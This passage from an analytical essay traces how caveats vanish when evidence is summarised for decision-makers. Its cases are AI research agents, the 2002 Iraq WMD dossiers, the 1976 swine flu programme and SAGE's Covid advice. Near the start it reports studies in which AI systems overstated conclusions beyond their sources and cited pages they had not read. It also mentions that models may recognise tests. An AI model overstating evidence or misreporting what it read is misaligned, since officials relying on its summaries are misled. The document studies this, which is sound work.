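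Newer systems still have the problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined research reports by seven AI systems, including GPT Sol 5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research. They collected each report's main conclusions and searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them. Another AI model then scored how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. On all four sets of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the sources justified. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%.

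One recurring fault was that the systems combined several findings, each with some support, into a conclusion that no source had tested. This is much like combining the three 70% judgements about Model X.

The systems had often not read what they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying otherwise on extracts from search results. The researchers repeated part of the test with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, and with both. The table gives the share of conclusions that remained materially overstated:

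| What the system received | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when the AI judge marked a conclusion as materially overstated, a human checker agreed 62% of the time. The improvement in the last row is still large enough to matter. An official who asks for an AI summary should supply the whole assessment and ask for its limits, since neither step helps much alone.

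Giving the AI only an executive summary could make things worse. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. The study covered one model and a small set of journals. If the result holds for government papers, a caveat missing from the executive summary would stay missing however well the AI performed. One such caveat is the disagreement over loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues left out of their executive summary.

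Confidence levels may be especially vulnerable. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated predictions and asked them to choose words for how likely an event was and how uncertain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same words when they saw the same numbers again, but the words often didn't rank the predictions in the same order as the numbers, particularly for uncertainty. Giving the models the correct summary statistics did not fix this. Most of the nine were small, although one was GPT-5.4.

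Governments use AI tools on papers for ministers. UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service* described one British tool, Redbox, as a way to question and summarise the documents that go into ministers' red boxes, the cases that hold their official papers. The Institute for Government, a think tank, put its users at more than 1,000 across the Cabinet Office and the science department. According to Dennen's *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, the government closed the central version in December 2025, but the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had developed its own to summarise long policy documents, reports and briefings, with a person responsible for any decision. By February, DBT (2026) listed quality checks on ministerial submissions among the uses of its renamed tool.

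Rules and record-keeping differ between governments. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, found that Irish departments let civil servants use some AI tools but not to generate answers for members of parliament or journalists. New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, has tried Microsoft's Copilot for drafting replies to ministerial correspondence. The tests of AI summaries used research papers and medical notes, so they cannot show how often caveats would be lost in any of these government uses. But they suggest that a human check will fail if the person compares the summary only with her general sense of the subject. She has to compare it with the original, which takes much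 of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Readers who are already too sure

A caveat can also appear in a briefing without affecting the reader. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were studying at four defence colleges. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for instance that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

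When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every question. They did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Using words instead of numbers did not help, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

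Officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whichever possibility they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%. A minister with the same tendency who reads only that newer AI models behave better because of improved training will probably find that explanation too convincing. For the minister to weigh the rival explanation, that the models recognise the test, the briefing would have to include it.

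A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave more cautious answers. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would have scored better still by answering "50%" to every question.

The survey measured quick judgements made during a course, not real decisions, and no ministers took part. It also measured how sure people were of their own opinions rather than how they treat an analyst's caveats. Still, officials like these handle briefings, and they were about as overconfident as members of the public who took one of the same surveys. If the Canadian forecasts are typical of formal intelligence work, some of the analysts briefing overconfident officials are more cautious than they should be.

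### Do leaders punish uncertainty?

Many analysts fear that a number will seem more scientific than it is and make a reader rash. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received them in words. But when the professionals had to produce the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. In Friedman's later, larger survey, using numbers instead of words made no meaningful difference. Neither result gives analysts a good reason to withhold a figure they already have.

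Analysts also fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the reader's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit likewise tells analysts that openness does not undermine trust in their work, but acknowledges that decision-makers can react badly to uncertainty and may decide that a very uncertain analysis is useless.

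Van der Bles and colleagues studied members of the public, who had no decision to make. A minister has to defend her choice in parliament, and she might trust an analyst completely and still resent being given a range from 1% to 40%. The experiments therefore weaken the belief that leaders punish stated uncertainty, but they don't refute it. Even if the belief is false, it can lead analysts to remove caveats. An analyst who expects a bad reaction sends a single number, so the minister has no chance to show that she would have accepted a range.

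## How did intelligence on Iraq's weapons lose its caveats?

Before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, both governments told the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. The invading forces found no significant stocks. Official inquiries later published long extracts from the secret assessments, so anyone can compare the wording at stages of the briefing process that usually stay confidential. The most detailed British comparison is in the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after its chairman.

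### An assessment for military planners

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of intelligence chiefs and senior officials, agrees assessments for the prime minister and other ministers. In March 2002 it described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In August it said it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998, when United Nations inspectors left. On 9 September it warned that "intelligence remains limited" and that much of its new assessment rested on judgement.

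The JIC wrote the September assessment for military planners, who needed to know how Iraq might use chemical or biological weapons in a war. Even a small chance of such an attack would justify a commander issuing protective suits, because the expense is small compared with the deaths they could prevent. The Butler Review accepted that planners should assume the worst, but the same assumption can mislead someone who is deciding whether a war is necessary.

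The JIC's first key judgement was that Iraq had a chemical and biological weapons capability "and Saddam is prepared to use it". The warning about limited intelligence appeared only in the body of the paper. According to the Iraq Inquiry's 2016 report, the government later explained that key judgements were never meant to summarise a paper's main facts. A busy minister could easily have read them as a summary.

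The JIC's judgements had become firmer since March, mainly because of four new reports from three sources. One source passed on the views of senior Iraqi officials, most of whom assumed, without direct knowledge, that Iraq had chemical weapons. Another reported what was "common knowledge" in his circle. The third described mobile equipment that could produce biological agents, though his informant had not connected it with weapons. One of the reports also suggested that most Iraqi leaders doubted they could use such weapons at all, but the JIC left that passage out. The Iraq Inquiry found that most JIC members did not know how little of the information was first-hand. Some caveats had therefore disappeared before the JIC agreed its text.

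### From the assessment to the dossier

Prime Minister Tony Blair commissioned a public dossier on 3 September, and the government published it on 24 September, when Parliament returned early to debate Iraq. The JIC took responsibility for the text. Blair's communications chief, Alastair Campbell, told the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, that the dossier's credibility depended on it being the work of Scarlett's team.

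The British Government's dossier, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, replaced the warning that intelligence "remains limited" with an acknowledgement that it "cannot tell us about everything". The next sentence offered "a fuller picture" of Iraq's plans. A chapter on the role of intelligence said that the need to protect sources limited the detail the government could publish. A reader could reasonably conclude that the government held firmer evidence it had not published, but the secret evidence was thin.

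The drafters also cut caveats on particular claims. In March the JIC had judged that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons "although there is very little intelligence", but the dossier stated that Iraq was still working on them and left out that warning. It also described Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes that might be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. It included the caveat that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear programme, but not that they would need substantial re-engineering before such use.

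Blair's foreword went further than the dossier it introduced. He wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, he told MPs the same day that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". He added that intelligence is not always right and that some of the material might have innocent explanations, but this general warning did not help MPs work out which claims were weak.

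### Forty-five minutes

One claim changed a little at almost every step:

| Stage | The claim |
|---|---|
| Original intelligence report | Moving chemical or biological munitions into place for an attack takes 20 minutes on average and 45 at most |
| JIC assessment, 9 September | Intelligence indicates that munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" |
| Dossier, executive summary | The government judges that some weapons are "deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them" |
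| Blair's foreword | Saddam's military planning allows for some weapons of mass destruction "to be ready within 45 minutes" of an order |
| Blair in Parliament | Iraq has active plans for using the weapons, "which could be activated within 45 minutes" |
| Opposition leader Iain Duncan Smith, replying to Blair | Iraq's military "is ready to deploy" the weapons at about 45 minutes' notice |

The original report gave a range of 20 to 45 minutes, so leaving out the 20 made the claim slightly less alarming. Leaving out the kind of weapon was more serious. The JIC's staff believed that the report referred to battlefield munitions, which soldiers would move from forward stores to nearby units. According to the Butler Review, a well-organised army might hope to do that faster, so the figure was not worth drawing to the prime minister's attention. But neither the assessment nor the dossier included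 the staff's interpretation.

Without that interpretation, people could connect the 45 minutes with long-range missiles. A speaker on BBC radio that morning mentioned the claim and the threat to British bases in Cyprus in the same sentence. Later in his reply to Blair, Duncan Smith listed the British troops within range of Iraq's missiles. Blair said he learned only after the war that the report referred to battlefield weapons.

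A witness to the Butler Review suggested a more accurate version, which attributed the claim to "a source" and said that the weapons, the agents involved and the context of their use were unclear. That caveat is only 19 words long, so it was not left out for lack of space. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which had issued the original report, withdrew it after the war.

### A dissent that stopped short of the JIC

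Brian Jones led the section of the Defence Intelligence Staff that specialised in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He and his staff thought the draft dossier stated its claims with too much certainty. According to the Iraq Inquiry, they wanted to introduce the 45-minute claim with "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", but did not want to remove it.

Jones also objected to the certainty about chemical weapons production. His managers told him that a secret report justified the wording, but he could not read it because SIS had restricted access. The report came from what SIS called "a new source on trial" and described faster production of chemical and biological agents. SIS withdrew it in July 2003. The Butler Review concluded that Jones had been right to raise his concerns and that his experts should have seen the report. The JIC had no reason to know that the experts had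 not seen it.

Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, briefed Blair about this source in person on 12 September, and said afterwards that he had described the source as potentially important but unproven. Blair published the words "beyond doubt" 12 days later. The Butler Review said that the briefing may have given the source more weight than usual because it took place during work on the dossier.

### The case for the dossier

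Scarlett told an earlier inquiry that the dossier was meant to share with the public the assessment ministers were already receiving, and that neither he nor the JIC had designed it to make a case for anything. Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that he was happy with the dossier as a statement of "what we believed at the time". The Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* also records his view that the dossier had seemed rather conservative when it appeared.

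The Butler Review supports much of this. It found no deliberate distortion, and noted that early readers had thought the dossier cautious and even dull. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, saw it as a case for inspections rather than war. The Review concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence, but not beyond them.

Dearlove's defence shows that the intelligence chiefs were sincere, but it does not address the missing warnings. He told the Iraq Inquiry that he had long worried about the dossier because its substantial evidence was historical and did not come from current intelligence, a concern that would have been useful to MPs in September 2002.

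The Butler Review criticised the reuse of the planning assessment in particular. The drafters had put precautionary judgements about a possible war into a public document, in a shortened form "in which points were run together and caveats on the intelligence were dropped". The Iraq Inquiry agreed that combining the JIC's assessment with an argument for policy had been a mistake. It also criticised the dossier's use of the word "programme" for both a real effort to extend a missile's range and nuclear activities that did not amount to a programme in any meaningful sense.

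### The American estimate and its dissenters

In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, several US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the intelligence agencies. The agencies finished it in under three weeks, though one analyst told the Senate that the process normally took four to six months.

American intelligence agencies recorded their disagreements much more openly than the JIC did. The *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) included a two-paragraph dissent from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Most agencies thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau agreed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but considered the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment" and declined to predict when he might have them. It thought the aluminium tubes were most likely for artillery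 rockets. Nuclear experts at the Energy Department also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, although they accepted that the programme had restarted.

Part of this dissent reached the president. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that George W. Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate in early October. According to Mother Jones, the summary included the view of both departments' intelligence offices that the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. One page was therefore enough to report a disagreement and name the dissenters. In his State of the Union address the following January, Bush presented the tubes as evidence of a nuclear threat and did not mention the dissent. It is unclear what else he had read, because the White House refused to give Senate investigators his daily intelligence briefs.

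The public received a white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared its key judgements with those of the secret estimate:

| Subject | Secret estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of weapons | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" | The same words |
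| Production of chemical agents | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | Most analysts say centrifuges; the Energy Department disagrees | Most specialists say centrifuges; "some" disagree |
| Small drones | Probably for biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" say probably for biological agents |

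The white paper left out the dissenters' names, even though the Energy Department and the Air Force had the most relevant expertise. Readers who saw only "some" could not know that the centrifuge specialists were among the doubters. The white paper also added the American homeland as a possible target for biological weapons, which the committee found inconsistent with the secret estimate.

Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, describes a draft of the public white paper from July 2002, two months before the senators asked for the secret estimate. Some of the missing caveats may therefore never have been in the white paper, rather than being crossed out of the estimate.

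### Wrong judgements or missing caveats?

In both countries, analysts drew conclusions that were too firm for their evidence, and the public versions then left out warnings the analysts had given. No inquiry measured how much each problem contributed, but the documents allow a rough answer, which differs by type of weapon.

On chemical and biological weapons, most of the error came from the analysts. If the dossier had kept every caveat, the public would have read that the JIC judged from limited intelligence that Iraq had these weapons. That would have described the evidence more fairly, but the judgement would still have been wrong. In the American documents, the most important sentence was identical in the secret and public versions. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that "we assess that Baghdad has" would have been more accurate than "Baghdad has", but the conclusion would have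 been wrong with either wording.

The committee found that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support in it. Analysts expected Iraq to resume its programmes once inspectors left, and read ambiguous purchases as proof that it had. Even their statements of uncertainty tended to suggest that the programmes were larger than the evidence showed. They warned that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, but did not explain that there might be little to see. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration, and thought that more time on the estimate would not have corrected the fundamental errors.

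British analysts also relied on poor sources. After the war, SIS withdrew the reports of one of its five main sources and had serious doubts about an informant used by another. A third source had been repeating what others told him about chemical and biological weapons. The remaining two stayed reliable, but their reports had been less worrying. Davies (2005), in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, traces part of the problem to weaker checking of sources within SIS. Cuts after the Cold War reduced the service's staff by a quarter and put the officers who checked sources under the managers whose agents they were supposed to check.

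On nuclear weapons, the missing caveats did more to mislead readers. The Butler Review called the JIC's nuclear assessments "thorough, balanced and measured", and the American dissenters were right about the tubes. International inspectors concluded before the invasion that Iraq had probably not wanted the tubes for centrifuges, and investigators found after the war that it had used such tubes for battlefield rockets. Readers who knew about the re-engineering problem or the Energy Department's objection would have had good reason to doubt the claim.

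Caveats also disappeared within the intelligence system, which made later analysts too confident before anyone began a public dossier. The Butler Review found that when the Joint Intelligence Committee had deliberately adopted a worst-case estimate, later assessments tended not to explain that it was one. Analysts then treated these estimates, "shorn of their caveats", as accepted fact.

It is harder to say whether better caveats would have changed any decisions. Ministers had access to the JIC's warnings, and Blair confirmed to the Butler Review that his view of the Iraqi programmes had changed mainly because he was less willing to tolerate them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The omissions could have mattered more to MPs, most of whom had only the public version, but nobody knows how many would have voted differently on the war.

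The omissions also did harm after the war. In July 2004 Blair accepted the Butler Review's conclusions in full (Hansard, 2004). He admitted that the evidence had been "less certain, less well-founded than was stated at the time" (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). The Iraq Inquiry concluded that many people believed the government had overstated the evidence, and that this belief had damaged trust in official statements, especially those based on intelligence that the public cannot check. A future government might find it harder to win support for action even when its evidence is good.

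### A box on the front page

The Butler Review recommended that the JIC state any serious limits of the intelligence beside its key judgements, and label worst-case estimates as such in every later paper that used them. It also recommended a better channel for dissent within defence intelligence and more resources for checking sources. At the time, the JIC did not normally state confidence levels or minority views, so busy readers had to notice the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows".

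Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that since July 2004 the front page of every JIC assessment had carried a box describing the strengths and weaknesses of the underlying intelligence. This let the JIC give a clear judgement while showing readers how well the evidence supported it. British analysts now also rate their confidence in their judgements.

A box like this would have corrected one obvious fault of the September 2002 assessment by moving the warning about limited intelligence to the page ministers were most likely to read. But it might not have improved the JIC's judgement. Most members did not know that their sources were repeating assumptions, so they could not have put that in a box. The American estimate of October 2002 already included confidence levels and attributed dissents, and its main conclusions were still wrong.

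There is little evidence that the reform worked. Scarlett's testimony shows that the JIC adopted the box, but there appears to be no published test of whether ministers read it or make better decisions because of it. In 2011, President Obama received widely differing probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, so by then a US president could be shown disagreement in numerical form. The box is also printed only on the original document, so if a government publishes another dossier, somebody will have to decide whether to copy the box into it.

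## What became of uncertainty and dissent in pandemic advice?

In March 1976, health officials asked President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole United States against a flu that might never arrive. Ford heard no probabilities, whereas President Obama heard several different ones before he ordered the raid on bin Laden's compound.

That winter a virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, reconstructs what happened next. A later health secretary commissioned the book to learn from the episode.

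The experts advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) thought an epidemic was possible but unlikely. Neustadt and Fineberg later established that the experts' private estimates ranged from about 2% to 20%. The experts did not compare these figures when they met, because they regarded them as guesses. On 13 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo for the health secretary, David Mathews, that also went to the White House. It described "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter, a phrase very close to the "serious possibility" that had misled the State Department in 1951. Within days, Mathews turned this possibility into a prediction in a shorter message to the budget director. He wrote that there was evidence a major epidemic would come in the autumn, and that projections put American deaths at one million.

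Sencer's memo also left out an option that some of the CDC's advisers had asked about, which was to make the vaccine, store it, and start injections only if the virus reappeared. There was a serious objection to waiting, since flu can spread across a country faster than clinics can vaccinate people, but Ford should have been able to weigh the option.

Sencer argued that a government can better tolerate unnecessary spending than unnecessary deaths. The programme would cost about $135 million, so even a 2% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 might have justified making the vaccine. The odds mattered more to the separate decision to inject some 200 million people before anyone had found a second outbreak. If Ford had heard "2% to 20%", he would have had an obvious reason to ask whether the injections could wait.

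Ford did look for dissent. On 24 March he gathered a group of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, and asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody did, and nobody accepted his offer to hear doubts privately. He announced the programme that day. A few months later, Sabin argued publicly for a stockpile.

The epidemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The odds of an epidemic had only ever been 2% to 20%, but the public had never heard them, so the programme looked like a blunder.

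### How SAGE reached one view

Britain revised its method for providing pandemic advice after the 2009 swine flu. An official review by Deirdre Hine recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". When Covid-19 appeared in January 2020, the job of providing this advice fell to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a temporary panel of scientists from universities and government.

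Specialist sub-groups did much of SAGE's work. The modelling group, for example, compared results from several universities before passing its conclusions to SAGE. After each SAGE meeting, officials wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement and sent them across government once the co-chairs had signed them off. The co-chairs were Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. They often went straight from SAGE to COBR, the government's emergency committee, and briefed ministers orally before the minutes were ready. Prime Minister Boris Johnson therefore got much of his scientific advice from these two people.

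*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, found that SAGE's minutes left out minority and dissenting opinions. SAGE only occasionally attached confidence ratings to its statements. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, told the Inquiry that presenting a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards a particular policy. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have marked high and low confidence more thoroughly from the start.

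The Government Office for Science, which ran SAGE's secretariat and so had an interest in defending it, had replied to such criticism in its closing submission of January 2024. It argued that "consensus" meant a clear summary of current knowledge, often with an explanation of how certain the advice was and why, and did not require anyone to suppress dissent. When one team's result differed from the others, the modellers checked whether different data or assumptions explained it. If the result still looked sound, they reflected it in the confidence level they gave the group's conclusion.

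The records support part of this defence. Many participants described vigorous argument, and SAGE's minutes of 17 September 2020 rate several statements as "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" and explain that testing delays had made the estimates less certain. But that was eight months into the emergency. The procedure also recorded dissent as lower confidence. If four modellers are sure that closing schools would achieve little and a fifth is sure that it would achieve a lot, a minister who reads "moderate confidence" cannot tell that one modeller disagreed and could be questioned.

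SAGE also sometimes mixed likelihood with confidence. In the September minutes, SAGE called it "certain" that more infections would lead to more deaths and added "high confidence", which makes it unclear how much doubt remained. The Government Office for Science lists the British probability yardstick among SAGE's ways of stating confidence, although the yardstick's terms express likelihood.

Ministers had other ways to learn about disagreements. Whitty and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion when they spoke to Johnson, and departments sent observers to SAGE who could hear the debate. Both routes mainly helped the people who were present. Hallett could not establish whether observers felt able to challenge the minutes, and outside scientists could not challenge them at first because the government published no SAGE minutes until 29 May 2020. In Northern Ireland, SAGE's advice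 passed through more steps before it reached ministers. The local advisory group's minutes never went to the Executive, and the deputy First Minister, Michelle O'Neill, said she still did not know whether her advisers had been giving their own reading of SAGE's work or repeating the views of colleagues in London. Hallett found no evidence that politicians there had asked for the papers.

Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made the best practical argument for consensus. He argued that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person's judgement. One of the modelling group's chairs said that reaching a consensus took at most two extra days. Hallett concluded that the method had been effective on balance, and that recording every variation would have taken too long. The Scottish and Welsh groups told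 ministers when their members had failed to agree, which took much less work.

### The worst case as a forecast

A **reasonable worst-case scenario** describes the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took any countermeasures. Planners use it to work out how many hospital beds or graves a country might need. It usually comes without a likelihood, so a reader who sees only the number of deaths, and not the assumption about countermeasures, can easily take it as a forecast or dismiss it as improbable.

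By 29 January 2020 COBR had adopted a scenario of more than 800,000 British deaths and told departments to start planning. The Government Office for Science argues that its scientists could reasonably conclude from this that the government had heard their concerns. Five days later, in a speech on free trade, Johnson warned that the new coronavirus could set off a panic that went beyond what was "medically rational". The speech suggests that departments could be planning for a scenario that had not shaped what the prime minister expected. It does not prove that he had considered the scenario and rejected it, and he did not take over leadership of the response until 2 March. He later told the Inquiry that he, his officials and his scientific advisers had all underestimated the scale and pace of the threat.

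There were reasons to discount the worst case in January. Whitty pointed out that, of the five international health emergencies since 2005, only the 2009 swine flu had posed a significant threat to Britain. Containment in China still looked possible. If the scientists had stated a likelihood for the worst case, even as a wide range, ministers would have known how far the scientists thought this reassuring history applied.

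On 25 February SAGE gave ministers more useful advice. It described a package of measures that might reduce R, the average number of people each infected person infects, to about 1, which would slow the epidemic but not stop it. SAGE also told policymakers that further work was unlikely to change its conclusions in the short term, and that they would have to decide using the modelling they had. The minister with the £1 billion precaution needed this kind of statement to judge whether waiting for research was worthwhile. The government announced its first society-wide restrictions, which were voluntary, on 16 March. SAGE had not settled when the restrictions should start, so the delay was not simply a case of ministers ignoring advice.

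Some listeners acted sooner. Andrew Parker, who ran the security service MI5, heard Vallance and Whitty at a meeting in February and later said he had acted on their advice pretty much that day. Their spoken message was evidently clear enough for a careful official to act on, though MI5 had to protect only its own staff and work.

In March the advisers themselves were too certain. No official had cut a caveat from their advice, but the scientists had not given enough weight to how little data they had. Until the 13th the plan was to time restrictions so that they produced a manageable wave. By then it had become clear that Britain had several times more cases than the advisers had estimated. Vallance admitted to the Inquiry that SAGE had been "trying to be too precise" about the best moment and "flying blind" for lack of data.

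The scientists had also narrowed the options before ministers saw them, as Sencer did in 1976. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group was slow to study lockdown in detail because he could not tell whether it would be politically acceptable. Hallett blamed this kind of caution partly on ministers, who had not told the scientists what the government was trying to achieve.

In the autumn, ministers used a worst case as though it were a forecast. Draft scenarios formed part of the public argument for England's second lockdown, announced on 31 October. When deaths did not match them, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions. By then Whitty and his colleagues had explained many times that the scenarios showed what could happen under certain assumptions, but their audience wanted a forecast. Deaths did not reach the original figure of 800,000 or the revised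 one of more than 500,000 either, but because the country took countermeasures, the death toll could not show whether either scenario had been reasonable.

### What ministers understood

On 11 June 2020 Vallance wrote in his private evening notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". A week earlier SAGE had estimated, with significant uncertainty, that standing one metre from another person carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres away. The importance of a relative risk like this depends on the absolute risk. Ten times one in a million is only one in 100,000, while ten times one in 50 is a serious danger. Johnson reduced the recommended distance on 23 June. In its published review, the government acknowledged the higher risk and weighed it against the damage to businesses, so a better grasp of the statistics might not have changed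 the decision.

A note of 22 July described Johnson struggling with the idea of doubling times. If infections double every three and a half days, waiting one week for better data quadruples them, and a leader who does not understand this will think the delay does little harm.

Vallance was tired when he wrote these notes, and they describe only Johnson, but he told the Inquiry that the difficulty was not unique to Johnson. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. There were also questions that no model could answer. The modelling group wrote explanatory papers, and two of its members joined the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce part-time, but Hallett found that misunderstandings persisted throughout the pandemic.

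Ministers then left out most of the remaining uncertainty when they spoke in public. At 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, they used some version of the phrase "following the science". Hallett criticised the phrase for hiding ministers' responsibility for their own decisions and for implying that scientists held a single, fixed view. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, did better on 23 April, when she told viewers that the science would never be exact and that her government would have to make careful judgements.

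### Reassurance from the health department

Critics accused the modellers of being too pessimistic, but the Department of Health and Social Care was too optimistic about its own performance. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told Johnson's office that his department was managing the crisis effectively. Markson (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Hallett found these assurances were later "discovered to be unjustified". Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, knew that some colleagues thought the assurances were misleading, but the Inquiry saw no evidence that he corrected them.

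Compression made the message more reassuring, because "we are coping" reached the prime minister's office without an account of what the department could not do. Vallance said that Hancock habitually made claims without any basis, so some of the reassurance may not have come from a sound assessment at all. Hancock denied misleading anyone and said that nobody had raised the matter with him at the time, although Wormald recalled discussing it with him once.

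The assurances also affected how people treated later messages. By June 2020 the cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, was double-checking what the department told him. Hallett concluded that the false impression had "obscured the reality and the need for more action". A minister who received only the gloomy scenarios and the cheerful assurances could not have corrected for both by averaging them, because the scenarios concerned the virus and the assurances concerned the government's ability to respond.

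### Recommendations and the government's response

The Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, covered preparations before 2020. It found that ministers had not received a broad enough range of scientific opinion and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they were given. It also found that advisory groups lacked the freedom to express differing views and suffered from groupthink. It recommended that the government consider a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst-case ones, and bring in outsiders to challenge official advice.

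The November 2025 report was less critical of the advisers, partly because it assessed their work during the emergency. To keep uncertainty from being lost, it recommended that future minutes state the group's level of confidence, explain what is causing the uncertainty, and offer ministers a range of options. It also recommended short training in scientific modelling for decision-makers and press officers, ready for the start of an emergency.

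None of these proposals became one of the report's 19 formal recommendations. Those on scientific advice covered who attends SAGE, a register of experts, support for participants and the publication of advice. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) concentrated on the 19 and passed other findings to policy teams "for consideration". Officials may still adopt the proposals on confidence and training, but the response makes no specific commitment to them.

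It promised more on the formal recommendations. The Government Office for Science would refresh its register of experts during 2026 and look for a wider range of people, and it hoped to hold open calls for applicants in the longer term. The Office would also try to publish SAGE's minutes as soon as practicable. The government of the day could still withhold advice if publication might lead to "unintended or harmful outcomes". That exception could matter a great deal in an AI emergency, because a technical assessment may describe how to cause harm as well as how to prevent it.

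### The Inquiry's own summary

The Inquiry lost uncertainty when summarising its own findings, the same mistake it had been investigating. In the body of its report, Hallett wrote that locking down a week earlier "could have" led to an estimated 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%", and the press release used "modelling shows".

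In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation warned in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the Inquiry's summary overstated the certainty of the figure and could mislead readers about what it measured. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. The summary attributed the reduction to an earlier mandatory lockdown, but Neil Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London had produced the model, confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures forward by a week.

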